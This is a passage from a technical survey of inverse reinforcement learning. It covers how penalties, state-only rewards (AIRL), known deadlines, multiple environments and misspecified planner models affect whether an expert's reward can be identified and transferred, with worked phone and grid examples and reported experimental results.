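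Analysts often choose a penalty's weight by testing the fitted model on held-out choices. This test can show when a weight distorts the policy too much, but not whether the penalty led to the right compatible reward, because all compatible rewards give those choices the same likelihood.

### Selection and identification

A penalty can select a unique reward, but that reward may not be the true one. Belomestny and colleagues therefore call their least-squares reward a "canonical representative" of the compatible rewards rather than the true reward. To identify the true reward, an analyst needs a correct assumption that rules out all the others. One candidate is that the expert's reward is the compatible one with the smallest sum of squares, but few people would believe that about a bus manager or a taxi driver. A correct Gaussian prior is a weaker assumption. With it, the posterior accurately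 describes what the analyst should believe, but it can still be wide.

Choi and Kim drew the true weights in their grid test from the same Gaussian distribution that they used as a prior, and the rewards that Shehab and colleagues recovered for transfer did have two features, as assumed. These results show how much a correct prior can help, but an analyst with real data cannot usually check whether the prior is correct.

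Penalties can still help when data are scarce. Choi and Kim also divided their grid into 576 regions, one for each cell, and again gave each method only ten trajectories. With the same likelihood as before, the correct Gaussian prior reduced the error in the weights from 13.87 to 2.40 and the policy's shortfall from 1.06 to 0.40, so here it improved the imitation as well as the reward. Most cells had few or no visits, and the prior kept their estimated rewards from becoming extreme on little evidence.

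Analysts may also have outside evidence for a prior. Rust knew enough about engine maintenance to reject steeply rising costs even though they fitted Zurcher's decisions, and a roboticist may know that only a few of the measured features can matter to a task. When such evidence is weak, the analyst can at least try several reasonable penalties and compare the predictions. In the two-state example, predictions under the penalties above, including the recoded one, range from 72% to 86%.

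Shehab and colleagues cite another option, a 2025 framework by Lazzati and Metelli that selects the best reward for a given application, even if that reward is not one of the compatible ones.

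## Restricting the reward or adding environments, 2017 to 2024

A penalty picks one compatible reward without adding evidence about the expert. To shrink the set of compatible rewards, the analyst has to know more about the form of the reward or see the expert act under different conditions. With the right extra information, the reward is determined up to an additive constant, which doesn't affect the policy.

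### Rewards that depend only on the state

Suppose the analyst knows that the reward depends on the state but not on the action. The expert's preferences between actions can then only reflect where the actions lead. The formula for compatible rewards must give the same R for every action in a state, so for any two actions a and b,

λ log π(a|s) − λ log π(b|s) = γ[Pf(s,a) − Pf(s,b)].

In the two-state example with γ = 0.5 and λ = 1, suppose an expert stays in A 80% of the time and moves from B to A 80% of the time. In both states the equation becomes log 4 = 0.5 × [f(A) − f(B)], so f(A) exceeds f(B) by 2.77. Substituting this into the formula gives R(A) − R(B) = 2.77 as well, so the reward is determined up to an additive constant.

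The expert in the earlier version of the example stayed in B 50% of the time. No state-only reward can explain that expert, because the choices in A require a gap of 2.77 and the choices in B require a gap of zero. Cao and colleagues prove that a state-only reward exists exactly when equations of this kind have a solution. Observed choices can therefore refute the state-only restriction, whereas fixing the reward of an anchor action is compatible with any softmax policy. No state-only reward explains the phone owner's choices either, as expected, because the owner dislikes plugging in the phone.

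Cao and colleagues show that when a state-only reward exists, it is unique up to a constant under one condition. The condition is that a function of the state must be constant if, in each state, its expected value at the next state is the same for every action.

### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built the restriction into a method that works without known transition probabilities. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, or AIRL, trains a policy and a classifier against each other. The classifier looks at a state s, an action a and the next state s′, and estimates the probability that they came from the expert and not from the policy:

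D(s,a,s′) = exp(F(s,a,s′)) / [exp(F(s,a,s′)) + π(a|s)],

F(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

Here g is the candidate reward, and h is a learned potential meant to absorb any shaping. In each round, the algorithm collects behaviour from the current policy, fits g and h by logistic regression, and improves the policy using log D − log(1 − D) as its reward. This reward equals F − log π, so the policy maximises F plus an entropy bonus with λ = 1.

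If training converges exactly, the policy matches the expert's and the classifier can do no better than D = ½. This requires F = log π_E(a|s), which for a softmax expert is Q − V. If transitions are also deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, then

g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s) = R(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)

for every possible step from s to s′. Write e for h − V. Rearranging gives g(s) − R(s) = e(s) − γe(s′). The left side does not depend on s′, so e must be equal at all the states that can follow s.

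Fu and colleagues call two states linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. If all states are linked, e is a constant c everywhere. Then g = R + (1 − γ)c, so the method recovers the true reward as g and the soft values as h, each up to a constant.

### When a condition fails

A three-state example from Fu and colleagues shows why the learned reward must not depend on the action. From state S, action a leads to A and action b leads to B, and both A and B lead back to S. The true reward is 1 in A, −1 in B and 0 in S. Without discounting, a reward of 1 for taking a in S, −1 for taking b in S and 0 for returning to S gives the same best policy. If the two actions are swapped, so that a leads to B and b leads to A, b is now the best action under the true reward, but an agent trained on the action-based reward still takes a and goes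 to B every time it leaves S.

This example also violates the linking condition. A and B are linked through S, but no state can lead to both S and A. With γ = 0.9, adding 9 to the reward in S and subtracting 10 from the rewards in A and B leaves the expert's choices unchanged, because every visit to S leads to a visit to A or B. If a new environment lets the agent wait in S, waiting there forever is optimal under this false reward. If the expert could have waited in S from the start, S would have been linked to A and B, and the ambiguity would have disappeared.

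The argument also fails when transitions are random. A charged phone left alone is equally likely to be charged or low the next evening. At exact convergence, F must equal the logarithm of the owner's probability of leaving the phone, whichever state follows, which forces h(charged) = h(low). F is then the same for leaving a charged phone and plugging it in, but the owner leaves it 68% of the time, so F should differ between them. No g and h satisfy all the equations, so the exact convergence the proof assumes is impossible. Fu and colleagues suggest treating F in random environments as a noisy estimate of Q − V based on one sampled next state.

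Cao and colleagues add that the linking condition leaves the role of the actions unclear. If the expert has only one action, which can lead to any state, all states are linked but the expert makes no choices to learn from. They prove that linking is necessary and sufficient if transitions are deterministic, or if each state has as many actions with linearly independent transition probabilities as it has possible next states. *f-IRL* (2020), a method for state-only rewards, relies on the original condition and calls it mild. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes cases where AIRL fails even though the original condition holds, and replaces that condition with one on the rank of the transition matrix.

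Fu and colleagues also observe that, in practice, the classifier tends to fit the latest policy and lose what it learned from earlier ones, which makes the final reward hard to use for training a new policy from scratch. They reduced the problem by keeping samples from the previous 20 rounds.

### How well state-only rewards transferred

Fu and colleagues tested transfer on two simulated tasks. In the first, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze, and they moved the opening in the wall from left to right after learning the reward. In the second, a four-legged robot learned to run forwards, and they then shrank and disabled its two front legs. They compared AIRL with an adversarial version of guided cost learning, which classifies whole trajectories, and with a policy copied from the original environment. The scores are averages over five runs, and higher is better.

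| Method | Reward depends on | Changed maze | Disabled robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial guided cost learning | state and action | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| Adversarial guided cost learning | state | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| AIRL | state and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL | state | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| Copied policy | – | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| Training on the true reward | – | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, a policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward did nearly as well as one trained on the true reward. The disabled robot learned to turn and crawl on its hind legs, though it scored less than half as much as a robot trained on the true reward. With an action-dependent reward, AIRL did slightly worse than the copied policy in the maze.

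Restricting the reward to depend only on the state lowered performance when the environment stayed the same. On a running task with a simulated two-legged cheetah, AIRL scored 892 with a state-only reward and 1,840 with an action-dependent reward, which was close to the expert's 1,811.

### A known deadline

In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) allow the reward to depend on the action but require it to stay the same throughout a task of known length. The expert has fewer future rewards to consider as the task nears its end, so changes in its behaviour over time help separate immediate rewards from future ones.

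In the original two-state example, the reward with f = 0 and the reward with f(A) = 4 and f(B) = 0 give the same policy in an endless task. They give different policies when the expert has only two decisions left. With f = 0, the probability of staying in A is still 80% at both decisions. With the other reward, it is 75% at the first decision and 35% at the last.

Kim and colleagues prove their result for deterministic transitions and a fixed starting state. The probability of each path is then proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so the expert's behaviour reveals every path's total up to a shared constant. Each total is the sum of the rewards along its path, and if the paths are varied enough, the analyst can solve for the individual rewards.

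To test whether the reward can be identified, Kim and colleagues draw a graph with a point for each state-action pair and an arrow from each pair to every pair that can come next. If some starting pair can reach every pair in exactly T₀ steps, a task of at least 2T₀ steps identifies the reward up to a constant. If every pair can eventually lead to every other, such a T₀ exists exactly when no whole number greater than 1 divides the length of every cycle in the graph. An action that leaves the state unchanged satisfies this condition because it creates a cycle of length 1. The three-state example has only cycles of even length, so its reward can't be identified up to a constant however long the task lasts. An algorithm can check the condition on cycle lengths in time proportional to the number of arrows.

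Kim and colleagues apply this to experimental design. A neuroscientist who wants to infer what a mouse values from its path through a maze should allow the mouse to stay in place.

The result can fail when transitions are random. If every action leads to a uniformly random state, a mouse that strongly prefers one state cannot act on that preference, so it chooses at random, as an indifferent mouse would. Cao and colleagues extend the result to random transitions when the expert has enough distinct actions and the analyst knows the reward for the final state.

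### Two experts with the same reward

The other approach is to observe the same reward under two discount factors, two sets of transition probabilities, or both. Label the two settings 1 and 2. Cao and colleagues write the compatible-reward formula once for each policy:

R = λ log π₁ + f₁ − γ₁P₁f₁,

R = λ log π₂ + f₂ − γ₂P₂f₂.

The reward is the same in both, so we can equate the right-hand sides:

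(f₁ − γ₁P₁f₁) − (f₂ − γ₂P₂f₂) = λ log π₂ − λ log π₁.

This is one linear equation for each state and action, so n states and k actions give nk equations for the 2n unknown values of f₁ and f₂. The equations never have a unique solution, because adding c/(1 − γ₁) to f₁ and c/(1 − γ₂) to f₂, for any constant c, adds c to the reward and changes neither policy. If all solutions differ only in this way, the two policies identify the reward up to a constant.

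The calculation is simplest when one expert ignores the future. Suppose the first expert in the two-state example has γ₁ = 0.5 and stays in A 80% of the time, while the second has γ₂ = 0 and stays in A 35% of the time. For the second expert, the difference in immediate reward between staying and moving equals the log-odds of staying, −0.61. For the first, this difference is 1.39 − 0.5 × [f₁(A) − f₁(B)] by the formula. Setting the two equal gives f₁(A) − f₁(B) = 4, which identifies the reward as the second one in the table of compatible rewards, up to a constant.

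A change in the transition probabilities can do the same. One analyst wrongly assigned a reward of zero to leaving the phone, and observing the owner's behavior with the better battery would rule out that analyst's reward function. Solving the equations for both batteries together determines the reward up to a constant.

### The ten-state simulation

Cao and colleagues used a simulation with ten states and five actions to show the difference a second policy makes. They generated a reward and transition probabilities at random and computed the softmax policy for λ = 1 and a discount factor of 0.95. They gave the exact policy and transition probabilities to a numerical optimiser, which searched for a reward and a value function that reproduced the policy. They ran the optimiser from six random starting points, for 2,000 steps each.

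The fitted rewards were wrong, although they reproduced the policy's choice probabilities with errors of about 0.0001. Even an exact policy gives only 40 independent choice probabilities, too few to determine the 50 unknown rewards.

Cao and colleagues then added the policy that the same reward produces with a discount factor of 0.25. From the same six starting points, the optimiser now consistently recovered the true reward up to a constant. The remaining reward errors were on the scale of 0.1, about a tenth as large as before, and Cao and colleagues attribute them to the optimiser. The reward was far more accurate even though the policies fitted slightly less well than in the first experiment, with errors on the scale of 0.001.

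### A test before collecting data

Cao and colleagues state their condition in terms of which functions can solve the linear equations, and do not check it in their simulation. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Paul Rolland and colleagues, shows how to check it by calculating the rank of a matrix, which is the number of linearly independent columns. The matrix contains the coefficients of f₁ and f₂ and has nk rows and 2n columns. Two experts identify the reward up to a constant if and only if the rank is 2n − 1. The calculation uses only the transition probabilities and discount factors, so an analyst can do it before observing any choices. Each additional expert adds a block of columns to the matrix.

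In 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and five actions, the rank was always the required 35. When the two environments differ only in their discount factor, the condition is the same as the one for identifying a state-only reward from a single expert. A second discount factor therefore does not help identify the reward in the three-state example with S, A and B.

Rolland and colleagues also found a common situation in which no number of experts is enough to identify the reward. It arises when part of the state, such as the weather, changes in a way that depends only on its own past. A person may greatly prefer sunny days, but their behaviour cannot reveal this in any environment where they cannot change the weather, because the preference does not affect what they do there.

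For the same reason, this ambiguity may not matter for prediction. Rolland and colleagues derive a second rank test, which checks whether every reward that fits the observed experts would also give the right policy in a given new environment. They applied both tests to a model of a firm choosing how much to invest as its productivity varies randomly. With 400 states and two levels of productivity risk, the rank in the first test was 552 instead of the required 799, so the reward was far from identified. The second test still passed for a third environment with a risk parameter of 0.6, compared with 0.02 and 0.04 in the first two.

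They then assumed that the firm's reward is a weighted sum of three known quantities: output, capital after depreciation, and investment. This restriction raised the rank to its maximum of 803, counting the three weights, and identified the reward exactly, with no free constant. Combining a restriction on the reward with a second environment can therefore identify the reward even when two environments alone do not.

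### How different the environments must be

The matrix can pass the rank test even when recovering the reward would take an impractical amount of data. Suppose the new phone battery raises the chance of staying charged overnight only from 0.50 to 0.51. The matrix still has the required rank, but the true reward and the mistaken analyst's reward now imply chances of plugging in a charged phone that differ by only about 0.24 percentage points. Even if the observer knew the owner's habits with the old battery exactly, reducing the standard error to the size of that gap would take about 37,000 charged evenings, or a century. With the battery that stays charged 90% of the time, it would take 17 evenings.

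Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example where the analyst gets the reward backwards. There are two states, 0 and 1, and the expert receives a reward of 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. In the first environment, the actions have no effect on the next state. In the second, their only effect is that one action in state 0 makes staying there slightly more likely. The rank test passes however small this effect is, yet the negative of the true reward fits the first expert perfectly and the second almost perfectly. In a third environment, the agent can choose whether to remain in state 1. With λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, it remains 66% of the time under the true reward, while the reversed reward predicts 36%.

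Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore measure how different two environments are. In each environment, the shaping terms f − γPf form a flat n-dimensional space inside the space of all rewards. They compare the two spaces using principal angles, which extend the angle between two planes to higher dimensions. The smallest angle is always zero because both spaces contain the constant rewards. The next one, θ₂, is positive exactly when the rank test passes, and its size determines how much errors in the data matter.

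Suppose both experts come within ε̂ of the best possible result under the recovered reward. Then a policy trained on that reward in any other environment comes within

ε = ε̂ / [C sin²(θ₂/2)]

of the best possible result under the true one, where C depends on the problem but not on the angle. Halving a small angle makes the bound about four times as large.

The bound describes the worst case, and C can be very small. With an entropy bonus, 1/C includes the factor exp(2R_max/[λ(1 − γ)]), where R_max is the largest possible size of a reward. For R_max = 1, λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, this factor alone is about 485 million. The formula is therefore more useful for comparing pairs of environments than for deciding how many demonstrations to collect. In a simulated grid, one expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind. Stronger winds increased θ₂, and the recovered rewards were more accurate and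 transferred better.

A second bound covers a reward learned from a single expert. Although this reward is not identified, the bound guarantees that it transfers approximately to environments close to the original, where all the principal angles are small.

### Choosing the environments

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for choosing the environments that reveal the most about an expert's reward, when that reward is a weighted sum of known features. The method first observes the expert in each available environment in turn. It then repeatedly picks the environment where behaviour is most sensitive to the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. After the initial phase, the bound on the worst-case loss falls in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, apart from logarithmic factors,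 and does not grow with the number of available environments. For a new environment outside that set, the bound has an extra term for any part of the reward that none of the available environments could reveal.

Villin and colleagues tested the method on random problems with 20 states and five actions, using 100 demonstrations and ten available environments. The available environments either all differed from each other to a similar degree or included some that were much alike and others that were unlike the rest. The table shows the worst loss, multiplied by 100, over 1,000 new environments.

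| Method | Similar differences | Mixed differences |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after an initial phase | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Behavioural cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |

Most of the gain in the first column comes from using several environments rather than one. Choosing them carefully matters more in the second column. In both columns, the reward learned in a single environment transferred worse than a cloned policy. Skipping the initial phase worked best, although the guarantee depends on that phase.

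In a second test with 100 random mazes, active choice without the initial phase needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. It often selected mazes whose goals were blocked off. An expert who cannot reach the goal wanders at random, which shows that the squares within reach are all worth the same.

### How often the extra information is available

A state-only reward is plausible when the expert cares about reaching or staying in a certain state, as in the maze. It is a poor assumption when the actions themselves take money or effort, as they usually do in the choices economists study. Harold Zurcher's main cost, for example, came from the action of replacing an engine.

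Games and laboratory tasks can have known deadlines, and an experimenter can set one. Zurcher did not appear to be planning for a final month in his job. The deadline must also influence the expert's decisions as the model assumes, and the record must include enough decisions made close to the deadline.

A second discount factor is probably the hardest to obtain, because people do not change how much they care about the future when asked. Two people with different discount factors may well have different rewards too, and the analyst would need to know both factors. Rust could not infer even Zurcher's discount factor without restricting the cost function.

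Different transition probabilities are easier to find. Villin and colleagues point out that a robotics laboratory can easily change the mass, friction or starting position of an object, while each demonstration takes a skilled operator's time. For settings outside the laboratory, Rolland and colleagues suggest watching one expert whose environment changes over time, as often happens in economics. The change has to be large enough to affect behaviour, and the Danish car tax never changed that much. The expert must also have learned how the new environment works and still want the same things.

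The experiments in this section cannot show how often real people meet those requirements, because all the experts were simulated and given the same reward in every environment.

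## When the expert is not the assumed softmax planner, 2018 to 2026

Every method so far uses the softmax rule to turn a reward into behaviour, but real people depart from that rule in systematic ways. Skalse and Abate list hyperbolic discounting as one such departure, in which the value of a reward falls steeply over short delays and only gently over longer ones. Many people also avoid risk more than a softmax planner would. Applying the rule to someone who does not follow it can recover the wrong reward, even with unlimited data.

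### A planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who knows the expert's policy π and the environment exactly, but knows nothing about the rule that produces a policy from a reward. They call this rule a planner, a function p that takes a reward R and returns a policy. The observer has to infer both p and R, and a pair (p, R) explains π if p(R) = π.

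Any reward can be part of an explanation of the policy π, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores the reward and returns π. The table gives four planner-reward pairs for a phone owner who always plugs in a phone with a low battery and always leaves a charged one unplugged.

| Planner | Reward | What the pair implies about the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Returns π whatever the reward is | 0 everywhere | Acts from habit and wants nothing |
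| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action π takes, 0 for the other | Enjoys each action for its own sake |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action π takes, 0 for the other | Always does what is least enjoyable |
| Reverses the sign of the reward, then applies the true planner | −R | Wants the phone to die and plans as badly as possible |

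In the last row, the two minus signs cancel and leave the policy unchanged, so every sensible explanation of behaviour has an exact opposite that fits equally well. The second row resembles the compatible reward R = λ log π, under which the expert also doesn't need to look ahead.

Watching the expert in more environments narrows the set of compatible rewards when the planner is known, but not when it is unknown, because a planner can return the expert's policy in each environment and still ignore the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a 2017 theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to a machine that tries to serve the expert. The theorem implies that whatever the machine does, some reward that fits the behaviour makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

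### Why simplicity does not settle it

Preferring simple explanations does not exclude the strange pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. A short extra instruction is enough to run a pair's planner on its reward and produce π, so no pair can be much simpler than π. The first three pairs in the table can be generated from π with another short instruction, such as "find the action with the highest reward", so they are among the simplest pairs possible. Reversing two signs also takes only a short instruction, so the opposite of the true pair is about as simple as the true pair.

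The length of a description depends on the programming language, and the proofs assume a reasonable one. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, without proof, that the true pair of planner and reward is more complex than the strange pairs, because a sensible account of a person must include how far each choice falls short of what the person wants. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. But even if the conjecture is false and the true pair is among the simplest, simplicity still cannot distinguish it from the pair in which the planner and reward are both negated.

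### Assumptions about people and other evidence

People constantly judge what others want and what mistakes they make, and these judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from behaviour alone, and that an algorithm needs some of these assumptions too.

One option is to infer the reward from how the expert reaches a decision. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. She may want to win his money or to flatter him by losing, which are exactly opposite rewards in this hand. If she called because her cards are strong, she wants the money. If she called because Bob's confidence convinced her that she would lose, she wants to flatter him. An observer could tell which she wants from her calculation, though not from the call alone, but would have to know which part of the calculation represents the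 cards and which represents Bob's manner. That is much harder to work out for a brain than for a labelled program.

Other researchers build a particular bias into the planner, or try to learn the planner from data. In 2019 Rohin Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to reproduce a demonstrator's planning, either by using tasks with known rewards or by starting the network close to a standard planner. Skalse and Abate report that this approach met significant practical difficulties. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) point out in *Human irrationality* that, with human subjects, experimenters would have to infer the rewards from choices or statements that the same biases may affect.

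Outside records sometimes help. For example, Harold Zurcher gave Rust an engine price that did not depend on any theory of how Zurcher planned.

### Which errors are harmless

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask how far the real expert can differ from the planner the analyst assumes before the inferred reward goes wrong. They judge the inferred reward by two standards, both for the original environment and with unlimited data. The stricter standard requires it to rank all policies as the true reward does, while the weaker one requires only that the two rewards have the same best policies.

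| Assumed planner | Experts for whom the best policies still come out right | Experts for whom the full ranking still comes out right |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect maximiser | None but the assumed one | None at all |
| Softmax over Q\* (the 2007 model) | Any who take every action sometimes and the best actions most often | Those who differ only in temperature |
| Softmax planner | No simple description | Those who differ only in temperature |

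The 2007 model does well on the weaker standard because, in each state, its fitted Q\* is highest for the action the expert takes most often. If that action is the best one, the fitted reward has the correct optimal policy, however odd the expert's mistakes are. But a softmax planner does not always take the best action most often, because the entropy bonus can draw it towards states with many options.

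### A wrong temperature

Suppose the analyst sets the reward of an anchor action to zero in every state and assumes a temperature λ̂ when the true one is λ. Multiplying the temperature and the rewards by the same number leaves the policy unchanged, so every recovered reward is λ̂/λ times its value under the true temperature. With plugging in as the anchor, the phone owner's rewards are 1 for leaving a charged phone unplugged and −1 for leaving a low one unplugged. An analyst who assumes λ̂ = 2 when λ = 1 gets 2 and −2.

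This rescaling changes neither the ranking of policies nor the predicted effect of a new battery, as long as the analyst keeps using the same λ̂. Villin and colleagues add that small mismatches reduce performance only slightly. Measured at the temperature the analyst assumes, the expert's performance loss has an upper bound that grows with the square of the relative mismatch, so the bound for a 10% mismatch is one twenty-fifth of the bound for a 50% mismatch.

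The scale does matter when the reward has to be combined with amounts in other units. In Rust's model, λ was worth about $810. If Rust had not known the price of an engine and had assumed that λ was worth $1,620, every inferred cost would have doubled. An $810 price rise would then have counted as half a unit instead of one, and the predicted response would have been too weak.

If the expert's temperature λ varies from state to state, assuming a constant temperature distorts the relative sizes of the inferred rewards as well as their overall scale. Suppose an expert who ignores the future prefers one action to another by 1 unit in each of two states, but has λ = 1 in the first and λ = 2 in the second, perhaps from tiredness. The expert takes the better action 73% of the time in the first state and 62% in the second. An analyst who assumes λ = 1 throughout infers reward gaps of 1 and 0.5,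 and wrongly concludes that the expert cares less about the choice in the second state.

### A wrong discount factor

Assuming the wrong discount factor changes how an analyst divides value between immediate and future rewards. The phone's owner has a discount factor of 0.5 per day. Suppose three analysts know the owner's exact policy and that plugging in has a reward of −1 in both states, but each assumes a different discount factor.

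| Assumed γ | Reward for leaving a charged phone | Reward for leaving a low phone | Predicted chance of plugging in a charged phone with the better battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.24 | −2.47 | 32% |
| 0.5 (true) | 0 | −2 | 28% |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | −1.62 | 25% |

The analyst who assumes the owner has no foresight must attribute every decision to plug in the phone to the displeasure of leaving it unplugged tonight. The analyst who assumes too much foresight attributes part of each decision to worry about tomorrow, and so underestimates how unpleasant a dying phone is. With the old battery, all three rewards reproduce the owner's choices exactly.

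The general error follows from the formula for compatible rewards. If the analyst assumes γ̂, every reward that fits has the form

R̂ = R + (γ − γ̂)PV + h − γ̂Ph,

where V is the expert's true soft value and h is any function of the state. The last two terms are a shaping term and do no harm if the discount factor really is γ̂. The term (γ − γ̂)PV is the error, and it is large when the expert's future is worth very different amounts after different actions. It explains much of the gap between the running costs in Rust's short-sighted and far-sighted models.

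Wrong transition probabilities work the same way. The error in the recovered reward is γ(P − P̂)V, where P is the expert's belief and P̂ is the analyst's assumption. Suppose the owner still has the old battery but believes it stays charged overnight with probability 0.9, when the true probability is 0.5. The owner then plugs in a charged phone on 28% of evenings. An analyst who assumes the owner knows the true probability fits this behavior perfectly with a reward of 0.22 for leaving a charged phone unplugged, and so mistakes the owner's false belief for a preference.

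### When choices reveal the discount factor

Rust's data could not identify the discount factor when the cost function was unrestricted. In 2020 the economists Jaap Abbring and Øystein Daljord showed how a modest restriction can help identify it. The analyst needs an anchor action and two situations in which another action has the same immediate reward but different consequences. For each trial discount factor, the analyst recovers that other action's reward in both situations and checks whether the two values agree.

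The two batteries provide such a pair if the owner knows how each one behaves. The reward for leaving a charged phone unplugged, relative to plugging it in, should be the same with either battery. The observed choices imply that this relative reward is 0.765 + 0.470γ with the old battery and 0.946 + 0.108γ with the new one. The two are equal only at γ = 0.5, the true value. In larger problems, several discount factors can satisfy the equation.

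The data can also show that the restriction is wrong. If the analyst wrongly assumes that leaving a phone with low charge is as pleasant as leaving a charged one, the old battery alone gives an equation whose solution is a discount factor of about 4.8, which is impossible.

Even an identified parameter can be hard to estimate precisely. The owner's habits with the two batteries differ by only four percentage points, so reducing the standard error of γ to 0.1 would take more than 7,000 charged evenings with each battery.

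### Worst cases and restricted rewards

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, show that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct reward, contrary to what they had presumed in 2022. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where the rewards rank all policies identically, to 1, where they rank them in opposite order. A distance of 0.5 means that the rewards are essentially unrelated. If the analyst's discount factor is even slightly wrong, the recovered reward cannot be guaranteed to be closer than 0.5 to the true one, provided that the actions have some effect on the next state. The same holds for any error in the transition probabilities.

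In their discounting example, an agent can go straight to a destination or detour through a middle state. If we add 900 to the reward for entering the middle state and subtract 1,000 from the reward for leaving it, the changes cancel at γ = 0.9, so an expert who discounts by 0.9 behaves the same under both rewards. At γ = 0.91, the changes make the detour worth 10 less. An analyst who assumes the expert discounts by 0.91 infers the same reward in both cases and must be wrong in at least one.

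Their example for transitions is a grid with slippery ground, where a step to the right goes straight or to either diagonal with equal probability. One reward gives 1 for each of these three moves. Another gives −1 for going straight and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. Both rewards give leftward moves the opposite values, so they produce identical behaviour on the slippery ground. On firm ground, where steps always go straight, the first reward favours going right and the second favours going left.

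Small errors in the observed policy can be equally damaging. Suppose λ = 1 and the expert makes a single choice between actions A and B. An expert who prefers A by 0.01 takes it 50.25% of the time, and one who prefers B by 0.01 still takes A 49.75% of the time, so opposite preferences produce almost the same policy. Excluding small rewards does not help, because a large reward can consist almost entirely of a shaping term.

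Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They too construct a bad case, in which a demonstrator departs from the assumed policy only around the recorded actions, and the inferred reward is nevertheless far off. But they also prove a bound. If the reward has parameters θ that the data identify, and the log-likelihood is curved enough in θ, then

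expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence of the assumed policy from the expert's.

Here c measures the curvature, and the divergence is an average over the states the expert visits. They also bound the divergence in terms of the error in the discount factor, but that bound can be very loose. For two actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, it allows a divergence of 3.6, whereas choosing actions by coin toss gives a divergence of only 0.19 from an expert who takes one action 80% of the time.

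Skalse and Abate object that the curvature assumption is hard to interpret and that the data seldom identify a unique reward. Hong and colleagues themselves give a simple navigation problem that violates the assumption. Much of the disagreement comes from which rewards each side allows. In the phone example, where the analyst knows the reward for plugging in, an error of 0.1 in the discount factor changes the estimated reward for a dying phone by only 0.09. The detour example needs rewards in the hundreds that almost cancel, which an analyst may have good reason to exclude. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the rewards might weaken their negative results, provided the true reward is still allowed.

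### Experiments with biased experts

Chan and colleagues simulated biased experts, so they knew the true rewards. They altered one part of the Bellman equation at a time to produce short-sightedness, optimism, loss aversion, an illusion of control over chance, and other biases. Their main test used 20 random environments with ten states, two actions and 64 possible rewards. They computed the exact posterior over rewards from records of up to 30 steps, and scored it by the negative log of the probability it gave the true reward. Lower scores are better, and an even guess among the 64 rewards scores 4.16.

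Treating every biased expert as a softmax chooser made inference much worse than using the correct planner, and it could be worse than ignoring the data and keeping the prior. For example, a short-sighted agent in a small grid walks to a nearby reward because a larger one is beyond its planning horizon. An observer who assumes full foresight concludes that the nearby reward must be almost as large as the distant one. In many cases, knowing the kind of bias but not its strength still gave much better inference than the softmax assumption.

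When the learner modelled the planner correctly, biased behaviour sometimes revealed more about the reward than perfect planning did. In a simulated motorway merge, Chan and colleagues gave the driver one of four rewards and varied how many steps ahead the driver planned. Guessing uniformly among the four rewards gives a log loss of 1.39.

| Steps planned ahead | Score of the posterior | Similarity of recovered to true weights (1 is perfect) |
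|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 |

The most far-sighted driver merged in much the same way under all four rewards, so almost nothing about the reward could be inferred from its behaviour. The other drivers left the road to overtake when their reward gave enough weight to speed.

Hong and colleagues tested reward inference on demonstrators with simulated biases and on real people. In three grid worlds, the unknown reward was a single number, the value of reaching a goal past lava, and the demonstrator either underestimated a 30% chance of slipping or was short-sighted. In the game Lunar Lander, the unknown was the position of the landing pad. For the human test, they cloned a policy from the pooled demonstrations of ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues then changed the assumed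 policy in steps from near-optimal play towards the cloned human policy, and the error in the inferred position fell as the assumed policy got closer to the human one.

The error had to be small at the end of that path, where the assumed policy was the one that generated the data, but the experiments also found that small modelling errors along the way did not cause large errors in the reward. However, each task had only one unknown number, which left little room for the ambiguity behind Skalse and Abate's worst cases.

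### Why a good fit is no reassurance

If the reward is flexible, an analyst cannot detect these errors by checking the likelihood, because every policy that gives each action nonzero probability is the softmax policy for some reward. The model therefore fits a short-sighted, misinformed or perverse expert as well as it fits a true softmax planner, and a longer record of behavior only makes the analyst more confident in the wrong reward.

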